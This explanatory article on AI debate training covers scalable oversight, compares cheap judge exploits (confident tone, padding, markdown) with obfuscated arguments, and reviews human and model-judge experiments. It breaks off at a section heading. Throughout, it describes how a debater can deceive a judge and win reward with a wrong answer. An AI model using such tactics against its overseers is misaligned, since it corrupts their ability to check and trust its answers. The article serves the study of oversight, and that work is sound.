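# Which failure AI debate training reaches first: cheap judge exploits or obfuscated arguments

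## How debate training works and how a debater can win while wrong

AI debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers the trainer cannot check directly. Two AI debaters argue about an answer in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. Each debater earns reward when the judge sides with it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as an approach to what researchers now call scalable oversight, which means supervising systems that know more or can do more than their supervisors.

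The debate proposal starts from a limit on human feedback. People can demonstrate the behaviour they want on easy tasks and grade the result on harder ones. On still harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the grader to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its objection may also be flawed and need a rebuttal, which may itself be flawed. Continuing this exchange produces a debate.

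"Debate" also refers to a technique in which already trained models argue to reach a better answer. Debate training instead uses the verdicts to change the debaters, so whatever wins becomes more common in their later output, whether or not it is true.

### From question to reward

In the 2018 version, both debaters state an answer and take turns making short statements, and then the judge picks a winner. Several recent experiments give the debaters unequal roles. A proposer offers an answer, a critic argues that it is wrong, and in some versions the proposer replies. The judge reads the transcript and accepts or rejects the answer.

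A recursive debate narrows a claim by splitting it and arguing about one of the parts. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes. Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 1,000, and the proposer answers 169 when the correct answer is 168. The rules require a breakdown, so the proposer claims that 95 of them lie between 1 and 500 and 74 between 501 and 1,000. The judge can check that these add up to 169 but cannot count primes quickly. The critic, who can, objects to the second figure. The proposer then has to split that claim, say into 37 primes from 501 to 750 and 37 from 751 to 1,000, and the critic again objects to the second figure. After about ten halvings, only one number is left in dispute, perhaps 961, which the proposer has to call prime. The critic points out that 961 is 31 times 31, and the judge does the multiplication and rejects the answer.

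*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026; RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback) turns the verdict into a reward by sampling the judge model eight times on each debate. The proposer receives the share of votes in its favour, *r*, and the critic receives 1 − *r*, so each side gains what the other loses. If one of the eight votes had accepted the count of 169, the proposer would have received 0.125 and the critic 0.875. A learning algorithm then adjusts the debaters to make high-reward responses more likely, and the process repeats with the next batch of questions. In this set-up, one model plays both roles under different prompts, and each role has private reasoning that neither the opponent nor the judge sees.

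After training, Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the proposer's opening answer, as they explain in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post accompanying the paper of the same name. They compare the critic to a motivated defence attorney, who argues the case as hard as possible regardless of its merits. In their view, the critic may even lie, as long as the pressure improves the proposer's answers.

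### The hope, and what it assumes

Irving and colleagues rest the whole method on the claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a proposer who gives a false answer loses to a competent critic, and training pushes proposers towards the truth. They say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question, and support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require.

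Suppose a judge can do only quick calculations, ones whose length grows polynomially with the size of the question. If one system gives this judge an answer with supporting evidence, the judge can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check once someone supplies them. Adding a critic extends the range of problems the judge can settle, because the answer now stands if there is an argument *x* such that, for every possible reply *y*, the judge still accepts. Each further exchange adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of exchanges can also grow polynomially, perfect play settles every problem in the much larger class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. In the prime-counting debate, the judge checked about ten sums and one number instead of testing a thousand numbers.

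But perfect play assumes that the critic can find the flaw and that the judge can recognise it when the critic points to it. In the example, the critic needed correct counts for each half, and the judge needed to be able to multiply 31 by 31. Irving and colleagues questioned both assumptions. They asked whether a debater could make a statement with a hidden flaw that the opponent fails to point out. They also worried about belief bias, people's tendency to weigh an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

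Later experiments suggest that neither assumption is safe. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate on code and logic problems helped only when the critic was better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than the judge was when looking at the answer alone.

A judge can fail to recognise the right answer even with everything needed to decide. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge a debate over who was guilty in a detective story. Rewriting one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, for instance with jargon or extra length, moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The evidence for the pooled effect is fairly strong, but the study was too small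 to establish the effect for any one tactic.

Much also depends on the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate. Among the AI judges in one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from about 85 to 79 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance.

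### Two ways to win with a wrong answer

Each assumption can fail in its own way. When the judge cannot recognise a flaw, or sees one where there is none, a debater can engage in judge hacking, which means gaining reward through the judge's errors instead of through better answers or truer arguments. The simplest form is the cheap exploit, a trick such as length, emphasis or false confidence that works on many questions with little effort. A proposer might surround the claim about 961 with enough confident, official-sounding prose that a weak judge accepts it. A critic might win against the correct answer of 168 by announcing in capital letters that the count contains a fatal error.

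An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion, with a flaw that neither the opponent nor the judge can locate in the time available. Imagine the same debate about a vastly larger range, with a critic who knows by some indirect method that the total is wrong but has no counts for the halves. The critic cannot tell which half to attack. If it guesses, it may pick a half where the proposer's figure is right and lose the debate, even though its objection to the total was sound. Researchers running debates between people described this problem in 2020. A judge that rules correctly on any single step can still accept the false conclusion, because nobody knows which step to show it.

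### When ideal players still fail to reach the truth

A false answer can win a debate even if the critic sees every flaw and the judge never reasons badly. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) shows this in a formal model. A debate is defined as truth promoting if the true answer wins whenever both debaters play an equilibrium strategy (one that neither could improve on alone). A weaker version of the definition allows the winning answer to be off by at most ε.

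The main example is the feature debate. The world is a long list of numbers, called features, and the question asks for some quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on them. Both debaters know the entire list. Each may reveal *N* features, always truthfully, and the judge correctly updates an estimate using the rules of probability. A debater does better the closer its own answer is to the judge's final estimate and the further the opponent's answer is from it.

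If the true answer depends on at most *N* features, the debate is truth promoting, since either debater can reveal everything relevant alone. With one more relevant feature, the guarantee disappears, and for some questions the error can be as large as the scale allows. Suppose the question is whether all of *K* features equal 1, and they do. The honest debater has to show all *K*, while the opponent only has to avoid showing any. If the question is instead whether the number of ones is odd, a judge who considers 0 and 1 equally likely for each feature stays at one half until the last feature appears, so the best strategy for both debaters is to answer "one half", which is always wrong. A dishonest debater can also use distraction, revealing an unlikely problem so that the honest one has to use a turn to reveal the equally unlikely fact that cancels it.

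This model guarantees that flaws can be found and recognised, but the true answer still loses because the debate has too few turns. So the two assumptions are necessary for the original hope, but not enough. Kovařík and Carey also draw a practical warning sign from the model. If swapping the debaters' speaking order changes their rewards a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

All of this concerns the best strategies, which training still has to find. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a winning honest strategy may exist without the debaters ever learning it. In their model, the debaters never see the true answers and have to infer the judge's standard from its verdicts, so wrong verdicts can cause many more mistakes. For any constant *d* above 1, there are problems on which the best deterministic learner makes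 *d* mistakes if every verdict is right, while *k* wrong verdicts force at least some fixed multiple of *d* × *k* mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees labels, *k* wrong labels lead to about *k* mistakes plus terms that grow more slowly. These are worst-case constructions, so they don't predict how a language model will fare, but they suggest that having a judge who is usually right is less reassuring than it sounds.

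### A fixed target and two kinds of accuracy

In most debate training the judge is frozen, meaning nobody updates it while the debaters train against it. This is because correcting the judge during training requires knowing the right answers, and debate is meant for questions where the trainer doesn't know them. But a frozen judge repeats its errors, so a trick that earned reward early in the run will earn it again later. Debaters can learn such a trick without understanding the judge, as long as they make enough attempts to stumble on it and the reward reinforces it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the process prevents it.

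A small experiment from 2018 hinted at this. Irving and colleagues trained a judge to classify handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, froze it, and then let an honest and a lying debater take turns choosing which pixels it saw. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 per cent with random pixels to 88.9 per cent. The remaining errors clustered on 8 and 9, because a liar could easily pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, whereas the errors with random pixels had been spread more or less at random across the digits. The debaters used a search algorithm and learned nothing from game to game, but the search was enough to expose the judge's weaknesses.

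How much such errors matter depends on what one measures. Proposal accuracy is the share of the proposer's answers that are correct, and judge accuracy is the share of the judge's verdicts that are correct. The two can move in opposite directions. If 80 per cent of proposals are correct, a judge who accepts everything is right 80 per cent of the time and one who rejects everything is right 20 per cent of the time, though neither can tell a good answer from a bad one. Kenton and colleagues therefore track the judge with a correlation coefficient that accounts for all four combinations of verdict and truth.

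What the proposer learns depends on the difference in reward between its correct and incorrect answers. Suppose again that 80 per cent of its answers are correct, and that the critic pressures the judge into accepting only 30 per cent of the correct answers and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. Judge accuracy is only 42 per cent, but correct answers still earn three times as much as wrong ones on average, so proposals can keep improving. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent training run with this general pattern, in which proposals improved while the critic exploited the judge. If the judge instead accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 95 per cent of wrong but well-presented ones, its accuracy rises to 73 per cent, but training favours the wrong answers.

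The developer keeps only the proposer's answer, so the research group Arcadia Alignment uses proposal accuracy as its final measure. Its researchers replaced training with best-of-n, which takes less compute and means sampling *n* outputs and keeping the one the judge scores highest. On a set of coding questions, selecting proposals by the judge's score alone raised the win rate while accuracy fell, and adding a critic removed the effect.

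### Why the order of the failures matters

Judge exploits and obfuscated arguments need different fixes. A judge that ignores length and capital letters still can't tell which of a thousand steps is false if nobody points to it. A critic who finds every flaw still loses if the judge goes by tone. If debaters reach judge exploits first, the judge and the rules need work first, because training runs will go wrong before obfuscated arguments appear. If debaters can reach obfuscated arguments just as early, improving the judge helps much less, and the effort should go into stronger critics and into how a debate divides up its claims.

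Which failure comes first also affects how to interpret a training run in which no obfuscated arguments appear. Such arguments may be hard to learn, or the debaters may never have needed them because shouting already won most verdicts, leaving little extra reward for anything cleverer. Telling these explanations apart requires a run in which judge exploits such as shouting no longer win. It also requires questions with known answers, because a reader of the transcript can't be expected to spot the flaw in an obfuscated argument. This is one reason to run debate experiments on mathematics and code, even though a trainer could reward correct answers there directly, without debate.

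## How human debaters reached obfuscated arguments after easier tricks were closed

The closest example of a debate run in which easy tricks no longer win comes from experiments with human debaters. In 2019 and 2020, a team at OpenAI had people argue for right and wrong answers in front of judges who knew less than they did. When the team saw how a wrong answer could win, it changed the rules to prevent it. These changes stopped most of the dishonest tactics, but not obfuscated arguments.

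### The debaters and their questions

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the first six months. Two people who understood a problem well stood in for a highly capable AI system. One honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse answer by any means that worked. A judge had up to ten minutes to read the debate and choose between the answers. The team aimed for judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time because it wanted a systematic advantage for honesty, not just an improvement over having no debate.

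The researchers settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a firm grasp of concepts but little mathematics. One question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The questions were often too hard for attentive judges, but debaters could answer them reliably.

The first judges were crowd workers, who tended to rush. The team then tried smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on the task. The debates still didn't work reliably, so careless judging can't have been the whole problem.

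### Closing the easier tricks

At first the debaters exchanged free text, and the dishonest ones won by evasion. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest side pretended not to know what "density varying" meant and asked another question in return. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered, and each side ended up repeating its most compelling point.

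The team responded with a recursive structure like the one in the prime-counting debate. Each debater supports an answer with a few short claims, then objects to the other's claims. The opponent can concede an objection or contest it. One contested objection becomes the topic of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. Because the rules fix each round's topic, a debater can no longer change the subject.

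Breaking the problem into claims and debating only one of them made misleading framing harder to answer. A dishonest debater would break the problem down in the wrong way and make claims that were each true but together suggested the wrong answer. The honest debater had to attack one claim, and none of them was false. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a remedy called meta-debate. Every round includes an extra question about which answer is better, given everything both sides have said in that round. The honest debater can choose that question as the next topic and explain why the framing misleads.

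The researchers also stopped asking judges whether claims were true, and instead had them compare two answers to a question and pick the better one. A debater can exploit a claim that has no clear truth value, such as "The king of France is bald" when France has no king.

Shifting definitions were harder to stop. In the debates about icebergs, one debater argued that when the trapped air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, whose displacement does increase, or the ice together with the air, whose displacement stays the same. The debater meant the ice alone when the opponent denied the increase, but switched to the whole object when the opponent denied that water would spill. Each reply sounded reasonable within its round, and the opponent had little room to explain the switch in 250 characters.

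Researchers countered this with cross-examination. They save a copy of each debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the opponent is about to attack, so it cannot pick the convenient meaning. If it always says "the ice alone", the honest debater attacks the step to the water spilling over. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Researchers can save a copy of an AI system but not of a person, so the human debaters had to approximate the rule, for instance by going back to an earlier round whenever an answer was surprising.

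In theory, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to write down. Like the earlier result, this one assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power.

Some tricks came from the new rules. A debater who could choose the next topic could raise the same question repeatedly and keep the debate from reaching anything the judge could check. The team therefore deducted a small part of a debater's score for each choice. An honest debater who knows where the mistake lies regains the points by winning, while a bluffer keeps losing them. Barnes told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that the team worried about forced draws as much as dishonest wins, because a method that usually ends in a draw is useless.

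The debates also needed a rule against false precision. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99 per cent. If the judge rewards whoever turns out closer, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano instead scored debaters by the logarithm of the probability they had placed on the outcome. The dishonest debater then gains about 0.02 points on its opponent each time the claim is true but loses about 5.3 points each time it is false, so it scores lower on average.

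### The tactic that survived

An early case was a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther, in which Barnes argued both sides. She believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue that they differed, using the Bernoulli principle, which says pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. In the honest role she was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the faulty step. The rules treated an argument as sound if the opponent could not show a flaw in it.

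To prefer the perpetual motion argument for its simplicity, a judge would have had to weigh two whole arguments against each other. The recursive structure was supposed to make this unnecessary, because a judge who doesn't know the subject can't make that comparison well.

Barnes and colleagues also describe a counting version of the problem, in which both debaters know the true total but can only estimate most of the parts. Suppose the dishonest debater overstates the total by 8 and spreads the excess evenly, so each half is about 4 too high, each quarter about 2 and each eighth about 1. The estimates are too rough to show which part is worse, so from then on the honest debater has to guess, and each guess has about an even chance of picking the half without the error. After ten more halvings, there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the disputed interval still contains the error.

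By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and they had no rule that prevented such arguments. They credit Irving and others with raising the theoretical problem several years earlier. They added the observation that people could produce these arguments in ordinary language, on ordinary questions, and that the results looked much like honest arguments.

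### An obfuscated argument, step by step

The simplest example is a debate about whether RSA-2048 is prime. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes, which nobody had found at the time. Both debaters know the number isn't prime, because fast tests can show that a number is composite without finding its factors.

The honest debater runs such a test and defends it in two steps: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is always right when it calls a number composite. The dishonest debater argues as follows:

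1. A composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
3. RSA-2048 has no prime factor between X and its square root.
4. Therefore RSA-2048 is prime.

The dishonest debater chooses X so that the factor is equally likely to lie on either side of it. Exactly one of steps 2 and 3 is false, and the honest debater doesn't know which. A debater who could always tell which half to attack could halve the range about a thousand times and read off the factor. (Barnes and Christiano split the entire range of possible factors instead. That version has a gap, because one prime lies below the square root and the other above it, so the honest debater can always name a false half.)

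The honest debater can still say that one of the two steps must be wrong, since the test shows that the number is composite. But the dishonest debater can likewise claim that a step in the honest proof must be wrong, since the number has no factors, though it is hard to say which step. A judge who can check neither the proof nor the search for factors hears the same objection from both sides. If the objection is enough to win, a dishonest debater can use it to defeat any valid argument that is too long to check, but otherwise the false argument about RSA-2048 stands.

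With RSA-2048, the honest debater can explain that an error in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor of a 617-digit number, so a failed search supports the proof but is only weak evidence about the factors. Barnes and Christiano accept that this would probably work. They found no such difference in physics, because honest arguments can be long and fragile too. One honest argument reached around 30 claims with less than half of it written out. At the points where the debaters finally disagreed, the largest gap was between about 100 per cent and 96 per cent, and judges often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest answer.

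An expert may well sense that an argument is suspicious. For example, someone who has solved many mechanics problems might feel that reasoning about energy is cleaner than adding up forces. But that feeling comes from long experience, and the judge can't check it within the debate.

### One false step in 200

Challenging a single claim achieves little. Suppose the dishonest debater divides the range into 200 intervals, each equally likely to contain the factor, and claims that every one of them is empty. Suppose also that the judge can check one interval, which is far from true for a number as large as RSA-2048. One claim is false, so each claim on its own looks 99.5 per cent likely to be true. A recursive debate follows one path to a single claim, so the honest debater has a 1 in 200 chance of exposing the flaw. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) likewise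 describes the opponent as able to do no better than guess at random.

More challenges raise the chance of finding the flaw only slowly, to 10 per cent with 20 challenges and 50 per cent with 100. The judge also gains confidence slowly. Suppose the judge starts out undecided between a fully valid argument of 200 steps and one with a single false step, and then checks steps at random. After 20 sound steps, the judge should be only 53 per cent confident that the argument is valid. That rises to 67 per cent after 100 steps and 95 per cent after 190. Barnes and Christiano note that anyone able to make that many checks could have the debaters write out their full arguments and check them from end to end.

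In training, the flawed argument would earn the reward in 199 of 200 debates, and a valid argument would earn it in all 200. So the reward would barely favour the truth, even if the judge never misjudged a step.

Random challenges work better when an argument fails only if many of its steps fail. With 20 false steps among the 200, ten random challenges find at least one about two times in three. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can verify arguments that are short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors, but they think many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither. If the debaters have limited computing power, the class of problems that debate is guaranteed to solve shrinks from NEXP to the much smaller MA. Roughly, MA covers problems where a debater can write out the whole proof and the judge can check it quickly using some random choices.

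### Building one without knowing the flaw

A debater can make an obfuscated argument without knowing where its error is. Barnes and Christiano show this with a construction in formal logic. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim, F. It picks some claim A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both A and "A implies F". One of these assertions is always false. If A is false, it's the first. If A is true, it's the second, because an implication is false when its first part is true and its second part is false.

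The debater can repeat the move when challenged. To defend A, it picks another claim, B, that is equally likely to be true or false, and asserts "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A". If A is true, both hold. If A is false, exactly one fails, and which one depends on whether B is true. Splitting "A implies F" in the same way produces four claims in total. Exactly one is false, and it is equally likely to be any of the four. Every further round doubles the number of claims but leaves only one error. After eight rounds there are 256 claims, each of which looks 99.6 per cent likely to be true.

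In the looser version for ordinary language, the debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50 per cent chance of being true if its answer is wrong. The sub-claim has to sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. After the debater does this many times, either its answer was right all along or it has collected false assumptions from which it can argue for almost anything.

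When two copies of one model debate, a debater benefits from not knowing where the error in its own argument is, because the other copy can probably find any flaw that it can find itself. A debater that is stronger than its critic has an easier option, which is to use an error that it knows about but the critic can't see.

So an obfuscated argument needs room for many steps, and each step has to look sound on its own. The error also has to be hard for both the opponent and the judge to find. And the honest debater must be unable to convince the judge that a real flaw would have come to light by now. Otherwise, the honest debater has the same way out as in the RSA-2048 example. Limits on length remove the room for many steps, but they also rule out long honest arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) instead proposes rules under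 which the opponent doesn't have to find the error.

### Telling the failures apart in a transcript

When a wrong answer wins, the transcript alone is often not enough to tell why. The judge may have fallen for a cheap exploit, the opponent may have missed a flaw it could have found, or the argument may have been obfuscated. If researchers know the correct answer, they can test these explanations by rerunning the debate with one thing changed. The three tests proposed below follow from the definitions of the failures, but they are not an established procedure.

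Someone with access to the solution shows the judge the false step, and the judge rules again. If the judge still accepts the wrong answer, no opponent could have prevented the error by finding the flaw. If the judge changes the verdict, the debate failed to bring the flaw to the judge's attention, and the researchers still need to determine whether the opponent could have found it.

One test is to give the opponent two or ten times as long to search for a flaw. It gets no hints and no extra space in its reply, since a longer reply might win through persuasion alone. If the opponent soon finds the flaw, it had simply missed it before. In an obfuscated argument, the chance of finding the flaw grows only in proportion to the number of steps the opponent checks. With one false step in 200, checking two steps instead of one raises the chance from 0.5 to 1 per cent. In the discussion below *Debate,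 Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, one commenter suggests that extra resources would settle most debates about tasks such as finding the best option of some kind. Factoring is different because there is almost no partial progress between having no factor and having one.

To test whether styling misled the judge, an editor or a separate model rewrites both sides in plain language, keeping every claim but removing emphasis, boasts and padding. If the verdict changes to the right answer, the styling probably decided the original one. Researchers should also rewrite debates that the judge got right, because rewriting may shift verdicts in both directions. The test won't catch exploits that work through content, such as ambiguous terms or selective quotation.

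| Why the wrong answer won | Judge sees the true flaw | Opponent gets more time | Styling removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap exploit based on style | Verdict may stay wrong | Little change | Verdict often becomes correct |
| Flaw that the opponent missed | Verdict becomes correct | Opponent soon finds the flaw | Little change |
| Obfuscated argument | Verdict becomes correct | Opponent has to check most of the steps | Little change |

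One debate can contain more than one failure. For example, nobody might find a flaw that the judge would have ignored even if someone had pointed it out. Fixing only one of these problems would still leave the verdict wrong.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, argue about science fiction stories that the judge couldn't read. Judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates, compared with 74 per cent when they talked to a single expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer. The researchers read the transcripts of the roughly two dozen debates that judges got wrong and sorted the errors into categories, which could overlap. In 46 per cent of these debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38 per cent the judge had missed a clear argument from the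 honest side, and in 8 per cent rhetoric or style had swayed the judge. Only 4 per cent were hard to follow even for an attentive judge, which is the category closest to obfuscation.

Obfuscated arguments had little chance in these debates, however, because both debaters could search the full story for a passage that contradicted a false claim, and each turn was limited to 750 characters. Michael and colleagues also acknowledge that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies.

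### How far this carries over to trained models

The OpenAI debates give some support to the idea that easy tricks hide harder ones. Barnes and Christiano saw obfuscated arguments in free-text debates too, but couldn't tell how much such arguments helped, because a dishonest debater could already win through ambiguity or by changing the subject. Obfuscated arguments stood out as the main obstacle only after the rules blocked those tactics.

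The order in which human debaters found these tactics is weak evidence about the order in which training would find them, because the people were deliberately looking for loopholes. In August 2020, Barnes advertised for dishonest debaters who were "very good at argumentation and deception" and believed that some dishonest strategy should win. If the first group found no weakness in the rules, the plan was to recruit more people or offer prizes. Such debaters can study the rules in advance, design a whole argument and discuss with the researchers why it worked. The researchers also knew about the theoretical problem before they saw it in a debate, so they knew what to look for.

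A model in debate training may have no such plan, and it has to produce a working obfuscated argument before reward can make such arguments more likely. The OpenAI team also diagnosed each trick and wrote a rule against it before moving on, whereas a training run normally keeps the same rules and a frozen judge throughout. Even if the AI judge were patched, the patch might not stop a trick as well as these rules did.

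But a reply below Barnes and Christiano's post suggests that machine learning models might manage the strategy even though people aren't naturally good at it. A model can write hundreds of plausible claims in seconds, and the strategy requires only sub-claims whose probabilities the model can roughly estimate. Honest strategies may also be hard to learn. The OpenAI rules required judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. Barnes and colleagues worried that such judges might not reward a debater for becoming slightly more honest, so training would have no gradual path towards honesty.

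The human evidence for obfuscated arguments is also weaker than its influence suggests. Barnes told AXRP that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters could construct such arguments in general. The team had built a number of examples and judged from them that someone could become good at it with practice. In 2025, in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), she wrote that the recipe may fail for arbitrary claims, and that her honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics. They could have relied more on independent lines of evidence, so that a single error would not invalidate the whole argument. Irving added in the same discussion that later experiments had been too underpowered to detect the problem, so their not reporting it is weak evidence that it is rare.

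## The judge errors that are cheapest to exploit

Skilled people took months to arrive at obfuscated arguments. Other ways to win with a wrong answer only require a change of wording, and researchers have measured how much several of them shift verdicts. The judges in these studies were people or ordinary language models that no debater had trained against, so the measurements show what a debater could gain early in training, before it has learned anything about its own judge.

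A debater can sound certain, write more, agree with what the judge already believes, or quote selectively. Its opponent can do the same or point the trick out. Few of the studies test these responses directly, so there is less evidence about them than about the judge errors.

### Sounding certain

A debater can sound more certain by leaving out phrases like "I'm not sure" or adding ones like "very confidently". *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) measured how such phrases affected five model judges. In one test, each judge had to pick the correct one of two answers after common expressions of doubt or certainty had been added to one or both. For two of the judges, the percentage of correct choices was as follows:

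| Correct answer | Wrong answer | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 93.3 | 77.0 |
| Doubtful | Plain | 88.3 | 46.8 |
| Doubtful | Emphatic | 90.3 | 52.2 |
| Emphatic | Plain | 90.9 | 67.4 |
| Doubtful | Doubtful | 93.1 | 78.9 |
| Emphatic | Emphatic | 92.8 | 78.6 |

Phrases expressing doubt made an answer much less convincing to these judges, and emphatic phrases made it slightly less convincing. A debater with a wrong answer therefore does best with them by stating it plainly and admitting no doubt. But the researchers used only the 20 most common phrases of each kind, and a debater in training may find forms of emphasis that work better on its own judge.

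There is some reason to distrust a hesitant answer that a judge can't check, because people and models often hesitate when they lack the relevant knowledge. But the model judges also reacted to doubt in another test, where they had a reference answer to check against. GPT-4o accepted 73.7 per cent of one model's correct answers when they contained expressions of doubt, compared with 92.7 per cent when they were plain. Human judges were about equally accurate on plain answers (87.3 per cent) and doubtful ones (87.0 per cent). There were only nine of them, and they also had the reference answer, so this is weak evidence of how people react to doubt when they can't check.

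An opponent can cancel the effect by copying the tone. When both answers expressed doubt, accuracy was almost exactly the same as with two plain answers. But adding doubt to both answers still changed 22 per cent of the Llama judge's verdicts, in roughly equal numbers from right to wrong and from wrong to right. In training, this would make the reward noisier without favouring either side.

An honest debater that copies the trick may also have to hide real uncertainty. A judge then can't tell a claim that is 98 per cent likely from one that is 60 per cent likely. Pointing out the trick instead may not be enough. The researchers tried several ways of prompting the judges to resist it, and some helped, but none solved the problem. An opponent's complaint about tone would be a similar instruction from a source the judge has less reason to trust.

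Models may be overconfident in debates without being trained to be. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), ten models took part in 60 debates and privately estimated their chances of winning. The average estimate rose from 72.9 per cent to about 83 per cent during the debates. If one side wins each debate, the average should be 50 per cent. Even if every winner had ended up certain of winning, the losers would have put their own chances at about 66 per cent on average. The judges didn't see these estimates, so the study doesn't show that confidence persuades them, but it suggests that a judge shouldn't expect the losing side to sound unsure.

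*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) tested the effect of a forceful tone on model judges. One model explained a true answer neutrally, while another argued for a false one emotionally and with no hint of doubt. Small judges, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, sometimes chose the false answer with high confidence. But the experiment had no condition in which both sides were neutral. The false answers also came from a benchmark that draws on common misconceptions, so the judges may have leaned towards them before reading any argument.

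### Length and formatting

Longer answers often contain more useful information, so a judge that prefers them will often be right. A debater can exploit this preference by adding words without adding content.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) separated length from content by using a model to expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts. Five model judges compared each answer with its expansion and could declare a tie. On a scale from −1 (always choosing the shorter answer) to +1 (always choosing the longer one), Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer at −0.12. All five usually recognised real completeness, choosing a full answer over a cut-down version of it 88 to 100 per cent of the time.

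Formatting had a larger effect. Soumik gave the judges pairs of texts with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the markup for headings, bullet points and bold text. On the same kind of scale, four of the judges favoured markdown by +0.40 to +0.76, and GPT-4o by only +0.10. Two human annotators looked at 30 of the pairs and chose the markdown version 57 per cent of the time on average, while the four judges that favoured it most chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. The human sample is tiny, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that these judges favour markdown more than people do.

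People may still respond to length. In the detective-story debates run by Liu and colleagues, making one side wordier moved human verdicts towards it by an estimated 11.1 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.8 to 22.3). The wordier side also received an extra supporting reason, so this estimate doesn't isolate the effect of padding. The researchers had also discarded any manipulated debate that failed to move at least one of six language models towards the manipulated side, so ordinary padding could well have a smaller effect.

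An opponent can easily copy formatting, which should remove most of the advantage it gives. Copying length is less attractive because padding can bury the one sentence that refutes the other side. A word limit prevents either side from gaining by writing more, but the choice of limit still matters. Agarwal and Khanna gave both sides the same limit, varied it from 30 to 300 words, and found that most of their judges made the fewest confident errors at around 90 to 120 words.

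Nobody in these studies told the judge that the other side was padding, so the closest evidence comes from changes to the judge's instructions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict lowered Claude Sonnet 4's preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. Soumik found no method that consistently reduced the preference for length across the judges.

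Letting a judge discuss its verdict with another model may make it easier to sway with padding. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a judge compare two answers and then keep or revise its verdict after hearing from a second model, which criticised the judge's reasoning rather than defending either answer. Before any discussion, a 32-billion-parameter judge gave the same verdict with and without padding in one answer 73.6 per cent of the time. After one round of discussion, this fell to between 60.6 and 66.0 per cent, depending on the critic, and two more rounds did little to restore it.

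Ma and colleagues conclude that discussion amplifies bias. But their measure counts any changed verdict, and they encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge, so discussion could have made verdicts less stable in general without making judges more likely to favor long answers. Either way, discussion made the judge less reliable. Consistency fell much less, typically by no more than two percentage points, when a separate model read several independent verdicts and then chose one or wrote its own.

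### Agreeing with the judge

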